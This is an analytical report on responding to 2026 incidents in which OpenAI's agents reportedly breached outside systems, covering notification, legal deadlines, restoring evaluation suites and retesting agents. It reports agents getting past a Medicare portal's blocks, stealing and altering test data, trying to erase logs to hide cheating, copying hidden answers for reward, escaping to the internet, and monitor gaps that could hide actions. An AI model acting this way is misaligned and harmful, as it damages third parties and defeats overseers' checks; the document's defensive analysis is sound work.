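After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began searching the records of its agents' earlier training and evaluation runs. Business Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026), a syndicated Reuters report, puts the records at roughly 50 petabytes. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), the search uses about 7,000 Nvidia processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. AI systems pick out possible cases, and people then examine the evidence.

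OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, the latest widely reported total, and it expects to notify more. The total may include organisations that had no break-in, because OpenAI also sends a notice when it can't tell whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* lists four Australian government bodies among the recipients, but Australia's deputy prime minister said the agents' visits to three of the four sites appeared entirely normal.

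According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), the review works backwards month by month from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI first notifies third parties in cases where a model may have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed their site. That order is reasonable, but cases where a flaw is still open should come first, regardless of the damage so far, because someone else could exploit it.

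OpenAI uses the term "agent spam" for a less severe category, material that agents post on other people's sites, but it can still mean a lot of work for the site's owner. Fortune (2026) reports that agents edited a high school teacher's chemistry wiki almost 30 times from May to July. On a German programming wiki, moderators began deleting agents' pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI, and the researchers quoted in another Fortune (2026) article took this as a sign that OpenAI had found out about it.

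The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, whereas Hugging Face followed its playbook for security incidents. The distinction may help researchers, but the wiki's moderators needed a list of pages to clean up either way. A plan should base notifications on how each party was affected and leave classifying the incident for later.

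Besides customers with stopped agents and site owners, the people affected include those whose data the agents exposed. OpenAI found 53 cases in which agents had posted users' images to hosting sites as unlisted links, and it has worked with the hosts to remove most of them. Fortune reports that agents' requests to a Vanderbilt University page left one user's access key in a public log. Telling the university would get the log cleaned, but the key's owner also needs to be told so they can cancel the key.

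MeriTalk reports in *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* that OpenAI generally withholds the names of the parties it notifies when they need protection, and lets them decide whether to go public. This is a good default while a flaw is unfixed, though it means the public can't check how many parties were notified.

### The Medicare portal

The best-documented of these notices concerns a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, got round the portal's blocks and reached non-public files while researching spending on medicines.

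| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the e-mail | 85 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 89 |
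| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 93 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 110 |

OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" while looking up statistics, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said the agent obtained aggregate health figures and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records. The government agreed that the impact was relatively minor. Most of the criticism was about the delay, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called "way too long".

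The e-mail itself was fairly good. As quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it described how the agent had made the server carry out instructions, what the agent had read and the small test file it had created. The e-mail also listed the kinds of harm OpenAI had found no evidence of, and offered a briefing.

OpenAI sent its message to an address for security tips from the public. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said staff checked that inbox once a day and it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, heard about it only that afternoon. A phone call from OpenAI to the directorate on the first day would at least have shown that the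 message was genuine.

Services Australia was also slow, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office knew. The sender can shorten such delays by listing in its notice every other authority it has told. The notice should also state whether and when the sender intends to publish. On 18 September the minister's staff read in the press that OpenAI had begun publishing incident reports, and worried that their own incident might be next. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

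Those reports came from a voluntary framework that OpenAI had released two days earlier. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases needing minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that may require notice to a third party, have no fixed timetable. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face case would have counted as complex.

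Delaying publication can protect an outsider until it has fixed the flaw, but that doesn't justify delaying the private notice. The portal was still online 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach, and its owner did not know it needed fixing.

At the hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately, is reviewing agents' work back to November 2025, and would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

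A plan to notify people "immediately" needs to define what starts the notification deadline. A workable rule would be to give notice within 24 hours of a person confirming that an agent entered a particular outside system without permission. The plan also needs to limit how long a flagged case can wait for that confirmation, or the backlog will still delay notice.

### Early notice or firm notice

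The operators in the earlier cases gave notice at very different stages of their investigations.

| Notice | Interval | What the sender knew |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise to customers | 36 hours from the first known sign-in | Not the full list of affected applications |
| DigiCert to customers | 43 hours from finding the cause | The full list of certificates |
| Hugging Face to the public | 3 days from the agents' last recorded action | Not yet whether the agents had reached customers' data |
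| Anthropic to outsiders | 3 days from identifying the incidents | What had happened in each of three incidents |
| OpenAI to Services Australia | At least 29 days from recording the breach | What the agent had done on the server |

The intervals start from different events, so they can't be ranked against each other. Still, these cases suggest that sending a notice early does not in itself make it harmful. ConnectWise's first notice was misleading about containment, and Salesloft's left out the theft. Hugging Face said what it was still checking, so its users could decide whether to replace their tokens.

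Waiting to identify the affected customers before sending a notice spares the others unnecessary work, but it leaves the affected ones exposed for longer. Suppose a platform has 600 customers, and each would spend three hours on checks after a warning. Waiting two days to narrow the list to the 60 who are affected would save the other 540 a total of 1,620 hours, worth $97,200 at $60 an hour. It would also leave the 60 exposed for 48 hours each, or 2,880 hours in total. Waiting is cheaper only if an hour of exposure costs a customer less than about $34, which is unlikely for an agent that can issue refunds.

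Customers also stop reading notices after repeated false alarms. The sender can make this less likely by telling each customer whether it is confirmed as affected, possibly affected or cleared, and by updating that status as the evidence improves.

The case for secrecy is weaker after a mass revocation than before it, because an intruder whose tokens have stopped working already knows that something has happened. However, details of a flaw that an affected outsider has not yet fixed should go in a private message.

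OpenAI (2026) kept its July notice current by adding dated updates to the same page. Readers can then see what changed, as long as the sender marks corrections as clearly as new information. OpenAI's 28 July update needed a correction a day later because of the missed checkpoint.

### The first notice to customers

The first notice should let customers act without knowing the cause. It should give identifiers that an administrator can paste into a log search, and times with their time zone. It should cover what not to do as fully as what to do, since a worried administrator may delete an agent and the evidence with it. The sender also has to say what it can't see, as ConnectWise did about its customers' logs, or customers will assume it has checked everything.

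The hypothetical platform in the 600-tenant schedule could send this at 03:00, after phoning the hospitals:

> **All your agents have stopped. Your staff need to take over their work.** This is notice 1 for incident 4471, sent Saturday at 03:00 UTC. We found signs that someone had entered the server that controls our agents' access. We stopped giving the agents new access at 02:15 UTC and had cut their outside connections by 02:30. We do not know how the server was entered, or whether anyone has reached your data. This affects every agent in your tenant. We have attached the agents' identifiers and a list of the outside services they could use. Please assign staff to refunds and appointments now. Please also cancel any password or key for another company's service that you stored with us, using that company's own dashboard and starting with payments. Save your logs from those services, going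 back at least 30 days. Please do not delete agents, store new keys with us or approve any request to reconnect. We cannot see what happened inside the outside services, so you or those companies will need to check. We will post the next update by 07:00 UTC, even if we have nothing new to report. We will never ask you for a password, key or payment because of this incident. To check that this notice is real, phone the number in your contract and quote the incident number. Do not use a number or link from a message.

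The platform should write most of this beforehand and leave blanks for the times and identifiers. Someone who has not worked on the incident should read it before it goes out, since the responders may no longer notice which terms a customer won't know.

Four hours is a realistic interval between updates during the first day. Hourly updates would take responders away from the search, and missing a promised one would make customers suspect that something had got worse.

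### When the usual channel is compromised

An intruder who controls the sender's e-mail can read the notice, change it or send a convincing false one asking customers to "reconnect" through a malicious page. The agents are also a risky channel, because one that sorts a customer's inbox could file the notice away or summarise it wrongly before anyone reads it. An agent under an intruder's control could also tell the customer that everything is fine.

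The plan needs a channel that shares no credentials with the platform and that no agent reads. A status page can serve as this channel if another company hosts it and staff sign in to it with separate accounts. Telephone calls are slower but manageable. At five minutes a call, 20 people can reach 600 customers in two and a half hours if every customer answers. Each customer should name two contacts in advance, including one who works outside office hours.

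The sender can digitally sign written notices with a key that it keeps offline and uses for nothing else. Customers need the matching public key before the incident, printed in the contract or handed over at a yearly test. Few small companies will check a signature in the middle of the night, so the telephone number remains necessary. A copy of the call list and the regulators' contact details has to be kept outside the compromised system.

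Outsiders have no contract to check a notice against, and an unexpected message saying that an AI agent has entered their server sounds like a scam. To show that the notice is real, the sender can put a reference number on its official website and ask the national cyber agency to vouch for the message. If nobody acknowledges the notice within a day, the sender should try another route, such as a small site's hosting company, which can usually contact the site's owner.

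### Legal deadlines

OpenAI has argued that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web answers that OpenAI has signed one, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Several laws also set reporting deadlines, but they are changing quickly. The EU and New York both amended their AI rules in 2026, and the European Commission has proposed a longer deadline for reporting data breaches. The table is a starting point, and a lawyer should check each entry against the current official text before an operator relies on it.

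| Rule | What the organisation must report | What starts the clock | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | A breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Becoming aware of the breach | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | The Act names no separate event | Without undue delay |
| The AI Act's code of practice | The same, for developers that signed the code | Becoming aware that the model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
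| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | A flaw in a product that attackers are using, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | Becoming aware of either | 24 hours, with a fuller report at 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | Discovering the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | Determining that the incident occurred | 72 hours |

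The breach or harm behind a mass revocation, not the revocation itself, triggers these duties and starts their deadlines. If a vendor finds that its template gave agents too many permissions and revokes 6,000 of those agents, with no sign that anyone exploited the error, it may owe its customers a notice under their contracts but normally owes these authorities nothing.

Under the GDPR, the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach applies to the organisation that decides how the personal data is used, which for the invoice agents is normally the customer. The vendor must tell that customer about the breach without undue delay. A vendor's notice can therefore start the deadline for hundreds of customers at once, and each will need to know quickly whether the breach involves its data. The law lets organisations send details in stages, so incomplete information does not justify missing the deadline.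 If the breach poses a high risk to people, the customer must tell them too.

"Aware" means being reasonably certain. Revoking access on a 14 per cent suspicion does not by itself meet that standard, but the operator must still investigate promptly. European data protection authorities can also treat a temporary loss of access to personal data as a breach, so a revocation that locks a hospital out of patient records needs its own legal check.

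The AI Act's duty falls on the model's developer, so it usually doesn't apply to a company that builds agents on someone else's model. A separate reporting rule covers high-risk AI systems, but the EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest. It is less clear how the Act treats an internal research model that its developer never put on the market, like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

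The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices sold in the EU, but a purely hosted service may fall outside it. For products it covers, a stolen signing key could well count as a severe incident even before anyone misuses it. The maker must also inform affected users.

California's definition is much narrower than its name suggests. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A breach like the one in Australia, which exposed statistics and hurt nobody, would probably not qualify. New York's law is similar but gives developers much less time to report. A cautious developer would count New York's deadline from when it has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, without waiting for a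 formal finding.

Most of these deadlines depend on what an organisation knew and when, so one responder should log the time of each significant finding and who received it. OpenAI's 12 August record made it possible to separate the weeks before the company knew about the Medicare breach from the 29 days when it knew but had not yet told the agency.

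## Restoring trust in evaluation suites and tools

The hypothetical platform has to test its 4,000 agents before readmitting them, but an intruder with administrator access may have reached the tests too. The intruder could have copied the answer key, changed the tasks or edited the scoring program. A compromised agent might then pass, and the platform would readmit it.

Before it tests any agent, the platform therefore has to restore the evaluation suite using evidence from outside the systems the intruder could reach. It has to be just as careful with its responders' scanners and build tools. In March 2026 attackers turned Trivy, a popular security scanner, into a tool for stealing credentials, and its scans still looked normal.

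### Leaked answers, altered tasks and altered scores

| What happened to the suite | Effect on scores | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
| Someone read the answers or hidden tasks | Agents that have seen them score too high | Replace the exposed tasks |
| Someone changed a task or its test environment | Any agent's score may be too high or too low | Compare with an offline copy, then rebuild |
| Someone changed the scoring program or the logs | Scores may bear no relation to what the agents did | Rebuild the scoring program and mark stored work again |

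OpenAI's July incident involved both a leak and an altered environment. OpenAI found that one agent had read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset on Hugging Face. Other agents took private files from CyberGym, a test of hacking skills, and one of those files was 731 megabytes. Replacing only the tasks in the ten rows would therefore leave much of the leak unaddressed. The operator has to list every task in every file the agents copied.

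Agents also replaced a trusted CyberGym image (the packaged software for a test machine) in the cache that supplied OpenAI's tests. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any of its systems had fetched or run the false image. That finding is less reassuring if it relied on records from the service that held the cache, because the agents later gained administrator access to that service and could have changed the records. Records from the machines that run the images would be more reliable.

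The model under test can also alter its own score. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* describes a 2025 case in which METR found that a model had tampered with a benchmark's measurement of its speed and received a high score for little real work.

OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to erase or alter logs to hide their cheating from the automated scoring. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scoring programs and monitors use. But a successful attempt would also be the hardest to observe, so test machines should send their logs immediately to a store where the machines can add entries but not edit them.

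### Repairing the suite

The quickest check is to compare the suite with an offline copy. Whenever staff approve a version, they should store it offline with a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. After an incident, they recompute the suite's fingerprints on a machine the intruder has not reached and investigate every file whose fingerprint differs from the stored one.

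The copy has to be older than the intrusion. OpenAI's agents first wrote a file to Artifactory on 20 April, more than nine weeks before they gained administrator access on 26 June. Someone who knew only the June date might trust a copy made in May. An older copy takes more work to use, because staff will have made more legitimate changes since it was made. If they change 30 tasks a month and need 20 minutes to review each one, checking three months of changes takes 30 hours.

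A matching fingerprint shows only that nobody has changed the file since its approval. Signed records of origin cover the steps before that. SLSA, a framework maintained by the Open Source Security Foundation, sets levels for how far a user can rely on such records:

- At level 1, the build process produces a record of how it made the software.
- At level 2, a hosted build service signs the record.
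- At level 3, the service also keeps its signing key out of reach of the software it is building.

A related system, in-toto, covers the whole chain of production. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever completes a step signs the fingerprints of its input and output files. If someone swaps a file between two steps, the fingerprints no longer match.

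Neither system helps if the intruder has the signing key, as OpenAI's agents did with Artifactory's. A valid record also doesn't prove the source code is safe. If an intruder gets a malicious change into the official source, the build service will issue a valid record for the resulting program.

Chen and colleagues find that signing is well established in ordinary software but only weakly integrated into research on agent security. Agents arguably need it more, because they load tools from many outside authors. Public registries for MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools, list tens of thousands of tool servers. Agents rely on a tool's description to decide how to use it, and the tool's author may be able to change that description after the operator has approved it. The operator should therefore fingerprint the description as well as the code.

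After an administrator-level compromise, the operator should rebuild the scoring program and test environments from source on clean machines. Two people can do this separately and compare the hashes of their results. A mismatch may mean that one machine is compromised, or only that the build process writes a timestamp into the file. Staff should remove such harmless differences before an incident, because they won't have time during one. They also have to empty every cache. OpenAI's false image had a trusted name, so a test could have fetched it from a cache even after someone had rebuilt the original.

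Rebuilding an evaluation suite can't make leaked answers secret again, so the operator has to retire the exposed tasks and replace them. This is slow unless the operator already keeps a reserve of unused tasks offline. The new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, so staff should run the same model on both sets before comparing an agent's new score with its old one.

The operator should keep scores from the affected period but mark them as unconfirmed, because many will be correct and the others are evidence. If someone altered the tasks or the scoring, the affected period runs from the intruder's earliest possible access until the operator restores the suite. If answers leaked, restoring the suite does not end the period, because a model may have learned from them. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent copied a hidden reference answer and earned a reward, which reinforced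 the behaviour.

Staff should then list every decision that relied on an unconfirmed score, starting with those about agents already back at work. If the agents' stored outputs are sound, a clean scoring program can rescore them without rerunning the agents.

### A build tool that hides its own corruption

Rebuilding from source works only if the build tools have not been compromised. Ken Thompson explained this problem in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), using the example of a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code a computer can run.

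Thompson described a compiler that secretly inserts a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. The login program's source looks clean, but a careful reader could still find the code that inserts the backdoor in the compiler's source. Thompson therefore added a second piece of code that makes the compiler insert both pieces whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker can then delete both from the source. An engineer who reads the clean source and rebuilds the compiler has to use the corrupted compiler, and gets another corrupted one.

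A corrupted compiler could compromise an evaluation suite by building a scoring program that passes any agent whose answer contains a certain phrase. Reading the program's source code would not reveal this. Building the program on two clean machines and comparing the results wouldn't reveal it either if both used that compiler, because the corrupted files would match.

David A. Wheeler's solution is to use a second, independent compiler. He presented the method in 2005 and developed it in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). The check has three steps:

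1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the independent compiler.
2. Use the resulting compiler to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the second result with the suspect compiler, byte for byte.

The compiler built in the first step will usually differ from the suspect compiler, because two compilers rarely produce the same machine code, but it should do the same job. In the second step, it should therefore produce exactly the file that an untampered version of the suspect compiler would produce when compiling itself. If the second step's output differs from the suspect compiler and the build is repeatable, the suspect compiler does not match its source. If the two are identical, the suspect compiler matches its source, unless the independent compiler contains the same trick.

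The independent compiler may have other faults, as long as it is not corrupted in a way that affects this check. Wheeler applied the method to real compilers, including the widely used GCC, and it detected one that had been deliberately corrupted. The method can't show that the source code itself is harmless, so someone still has to read it.

Few agent platforms will do this for every tool they use. An easier way to apply Wheeler's idea is to have a separate team write a second scoring program in another programming language. Both programs score the same stored runs, and a person examines every disagreement. AI models have no practical equivalent, because developers can't normally repeat a large training run and get exactly the same weights, so the operator has to rely on an offline copy of the model and its fingerprint.

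### Control runs

After the repairs, the operator should test the suite on agents whose results it already knows. One of these agents should use a reference model, a frozen copy whose scores staff recorded before the incident. Staff should run it with the same settings, tools and time limits as before, and check the model's fingerprint in case the intruder changed it too.

Besides the reference model, responders should run the suite on an agent known to fail, such as an old version that reliably takes a forbidden action. If the suite passes that agent, the scoring is broken. The reference model might not reveal this fault, because a model that never takes the forbidden action scores the same whether or not the suite still checks for it.

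Suppose the reference model passed 62 per cent of 200 tasks before the incident and 71 per cent afterwards, which is 124 tasks and then 142. The standard error measures how much such a difference typically varies by chance:

**√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200 + 0.71 × 0.29 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.047**

The rise of 0.09 is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of about two, so the result is inconclusive. If the two runs were independent and the suite had not changed, a gap at least this large would appear about once in 18 comparisons. The operator should not count this result as a pass, because an intruder who had altered 18 tasks could have produced it.

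Comparing the runs task by task gives a clearer answer. Tasks with the same result both times don't help to explain the rise, so the calculation uses only those that changed:

**standard errors = (newly passed − newly failed) ÷ √(newly passed + newly failed)**

| Newly passed | Newly failed | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 54 | 36 | 1.9 |

Both rows show the same overall rise from 62 to 71 per cent. In the first row, almost the only change is that the model now passes 20 tasks it previously failed, which is very unlikely to be chance. Staff can examine those 20 tasks, and if most of them use the same image, they should suspect that image. In the second row, results changed on 90 tasks, so the model is erratic and the operator needs more runs. Recording several runs before an incident would show how many results normally change from one run to the next.

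A frozen reference model can't show whether answers have leaked, because it has never seen them. Staff can instead compare an agent's results on exposed tasks and reserve tasks. If the agent passes 90 of 100 exposed tasks but only 60 of 100 reserve tasks, the gap is more than five standard errors, and the agent has probably seen the answers. This works only if the two sets are equally difficult, so staff should divide the tasks between them at random when they create the suite.

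Tasks that no model has solved can also serve as an alarm. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent). If a model passes one, it may have become more capable, but staff should first check for a leaked answer or a scoring fault. However, agents that can't solve a task may look for another way to pass. These unsolved tasks accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board. The operator should use them only in closely watched control runs and leave them out of the tests for returning agents.

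### How attackers returned to Trivy

Trivy checks software for known flaws. Many companies run it automatically whenever they change their code, on machines that also hold passwords and keys. Its maker, Aqua Security, had to deal with the same attackers three times in about four weeks.

According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers stole a privileged token in late February. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and rotated its credentials, but some old ones remained valid. On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of the Trivy scanner. They also redirected the version labels of two companion tools to malicious code, so customers who thought they were running an old version received the malicious code instead.

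Aqua attributes the attackers' return to incomplete credential rotation, and Microsoft (2026) also traces the March attack to earlier access. How the attackers kept that access is less clear. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, a vulnerability database entry, the team did not revoke all the credentials at once, and the rotation took a few days. During that time, the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials. Mondoo offers this only as a possibility, but it is a good reason to revoke every old credential before issuing new ones, as in the 4,000-agent schedule.

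Aqua says it contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC on 19 March, just under three hours after it began. But it warns that one of the companion tools was unsafe for another nine hours, until 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions of Trivy and some of Aqua's internal code. Aqua acknowledged that the attackers had regained access after it first contained the attack.

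The malicious companion tools stole credentials and then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. A simple control run would not have caught these tools. Staff who test a security tool should also record which outside addresses it contacts and which files it reads.

Checking the origin of the code would have worked better. GitHub had signed the original changes to the companion tool, but the attackers' replacements were unsigned and dated years earlier than the March 2026 code they were based on. The malicious scanner is a harder case because the attackers published it through Trivy's own release system. That system could have produced a genuine signed record for it, so a user would also have had to check who had approved the change to the source.

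Aqua advises users to select each companion tool by its fingerprint, because someone can redirect a version label. It also warns against relying on GitHub's "Immutable" badge, which appeared beside the altered versions.

Waiting a day before installing a new release would have avoided the malicious scanner of 19 March, which was available for about three hours and 20 minutes. Waiting would not have protected anyone from the redirected labels, and it would delay urgent security fixes. An agent platform could wait a day by default and let a named person approve exceptions. A platform that has already run a compromised scanner should replace every credential the scanner could read, even if the scan looked normal.

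### OpenAI's September pause and October restart

OpenAI paused training of its new models in late September 2026. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

NDTV, citing OpenAI's blog post, dates this escape to 2 September. Either OpenAI took about three weeks to pause training, or the date is wrong. NDTV doesn't explain the gap.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before the restart, OpenAI tightened security, barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it has fixed.

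After the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, OpenAI had paused certain research runs and reviewed each one before letting it resume. A general ban on internet access is easier to enforce than many separate permissions. But a configuration error caused the September escape, so a ban still needs testing.

Using agents for that test makes sense because they resemble the models the environment has to contain. But OpenAI was checking its own work, and its agents might all overlook the same flaw. Finding several flaws also doesn't show how many remain. OpenAI could estimate the number remaining by planting harmless weaknesses beforehand, as planted transcripts can test a search of old runs. Publishing the date of the last discovery would also help, since a flaw found the day before a restart suggests the search ended too soon.

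One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it created a security problem, but did not release a new version at the time. An operator who rebuilt a test environment from the latest official release would have reinstalled the flaw. A clean rebuild removes an intruder's changes but keeps the software's original faults, so the operator still has to test the rebuilt environment for weaknesses.

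On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published findings about OpenAI's monitoring system as it existed up to 21 July. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* explains that the two groups did the work between 21 July and 11 August, before the September escape, so their findings were not a judgement on the restart. Agents could have used one of the weaknesses they found to hide hundreds of their actions.

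OpenAI told the groups that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said they had not verified those fixes. The fixes may work, but OpenAI's assurance is the only public evidence that they do. The assurance also covers only production safeguards, while the September escape happened in research.

CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that the groups also estimated OpenAI's monitors could cover 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent activity by models at least as capable as GPT-5.5. OpenAI was expanding the system during the review, so coverage may have been higher by October.

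OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the groups had agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI remove sensitive information. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed. OpenAI could have the fixes checked without a full new review by inviting the same researchers to retry the weaknesses they found. The company should let them publish whether each one still works, even if the technical details stay private.

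## Re-evaluating and readmitting agents in groups

After the imagined platform repairs its evaluation suite, it still has 4,000 stopped agents and 600 customers waiting for them. Testing every agent thoroughly would take days. But many agents run the same model with the same instructions and tools, so the platform can test each combination once, in depth. It can then focus on what differs between agents, mostly memory and permissions.

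### What each compromise requires

The tests depend on what the intruder reached. In this table, a configuration is one combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions.

| Compromised part | Checks before return | Behavioural tests |
|---|---|---|
| Token | New credentials, and a review of every action taken with the old ones | Only if the review finds that someone changed the agent |
| Memory | The origin of every record stored since the intrusion began | Each affected agent, with its repaired memory loaded |
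| Tool | The tool's code and description, and any files it left behind | Every configuration that loads the tool |
| Standing instructions | A comparison with the approved text | Every configuration that uses them |
| Model | The model's fingerprint and training history | Every configuration that runs it |

An agent whose token was stolen takes the least work to re-evaluate, but responders still have to review its actions. The thief may have used the token to write to the agent's memory, in which case the agent needs the memory checks too. Dehghantanha also lists two easily forgotten places where an attack can persist: the index an agent searches for documents and the workspace where its tools keep files.

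A suspect model takes the most work. As Matsuoka explains, testing a model in a chat window can't clear it for use inside an agent, because the bad behaviour may depend on a particular tool, a set of permissions or something in memory. If eight configurations use the model, the platform must run eight sets of tests. Switching models doesn't avoid this, since it creates eight new, untested configurations.

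### Sorting 4,000 agents into 25 groups

To form the groups, the platform fingerprints each part of every agent and puts agents whose parts match together. The inventory should include the parts on Matsuoka's list that responders could easily miss, such as adapters (small add-ons to a model's weights) and the templates that format an agent's prompts. Suppose this produces 25 configurations with 160 agents each.

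Differences in permissions can split the groups. If one customer lets its agents refund $50 and another allows $5,000, treating each limit as a separate configuration could turn 25 groups into hundreds. The platform can instead test each group with the broadest permissions any member has. This works only if something outside the agent checks every action against the agent's permissions, a condition Matsuoka sets out. A refund limit written into the agent's own instructions doesn't meet this condition. The platform should also test the narrowest permissions, because an agent that can't finish its task may look for another way to do it.

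Memories can't be grouped in this way, because two agents with identical parts may have spent a year working for different customers. Testing with an empty memory clears their shared configuration, but not the agents themselves. Sampling doesn't help much either. If one agent in a group of 160 has a contaminated memory, a reviewer has to inspect 152 memories for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Software therefore has to scan every memory, and people can read the records whose origin the software can't establish.

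### How many runs are enough

If an agent fails in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the same rule that applied to reading old transcripts:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

After 300 runs without a failure, evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. After 3,000, they can be equally confident that it is below about 0.1 per cent. Suppose each run takes ten minutes and the platform can use 2,000 machines at once.

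| Plan | Total runs | Time needed | Limit on the failure rate if no run fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 runs for each of 4,000 agents | 1,200,000 | 100 hours | 1 per cent for each agent |
| 3,000 runs for each of 25 configurations | 75,000 | 6.25 hours | 0.1 per cent for each configuration |
| 10 runs for each of 4,000 agents | 40,000 | 3 hours 20 minutes | About 26 per cent for each agent |

Grouping gives a limit ten times tighter in a sixteenth of the time. This saving depends on the assumption that the remaining differences between agents in a group don't affect how often they fail. The ten-run plan is a quick way to check that assumption if each agent runs with its own memory and permissions. Ten runs would usually miss a rare fault, but an agent that fails half the time would pass all ten only about once in a thousand attempts.

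The 95 per cent confidence applies to one configuration at a time. If all 25 had a true failure rate of one in 1,000 runs, there would be about a 72 per cent chance that at least one of them completed its 3,000 runs without a failure. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 6,200 runs per configuration, or 13 hours in total. The extra seven hours are worthwhile because the search for planted credentials will probably take longer than the tests anyway.

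If each agent does 50 tasks a day, the platform handles 200,000, and even with a limit of 0.1 per cent, up to 200 of them could go wrong every day. Bringing the limit down to one failure a day would take 600,000 runs without a failure, or 50 hours on the same machines. The shorter tests can justify a limited return under supervision, but not full access.

### Runs that count for less

The 3,000 runs may consist of 100 tasks repeated 30 times each. If an agent always does the same thing on the same task, the platform has really made only 100 independent runs, and the limit rises to 3 per cent. Most agents vary somewhat between repeats, so the true figure lies in between:

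**effective runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)**

Here m is the number of repeats of each task, and r measures how closely repeats of the same task agree, from 0 to 1. With 30 repeats and r at 0.2, the 3,000 runs count as about 441 independent runs, and the limit is roughly 0.7 per cent. Runs without a failure can't be used to estimate r, because they all have the same result, but the platform can estimate it from control runs on an agent that sometimes fails. The platform gains more from adding new tasks than from repeating old ones.

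The result is also weaker if the model recognises tests. If it recognises nine runs in ten as tests and behaves well in those, only 300 of the 3,000 runs are evidence about its real work, and the limit rises back to 1 per cent. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no such evidence. The platform can't reliably measure the share of runs that a model recognises, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Tests built from recorded customer tasks, with personal details removed, are harder to recognise.

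The agent may also misbehave only under a condition that the tests never create. Matsuoka cites an experiment in which researchers gave an agent a hidden behaviour that leaked data, and the agent's score on a standard benchmark fell by less than 1 per cent. If the condition appears in one task in 10,000, a test of 3,000 randomly chosen tasks has about a 74 per cent chance of missing it.

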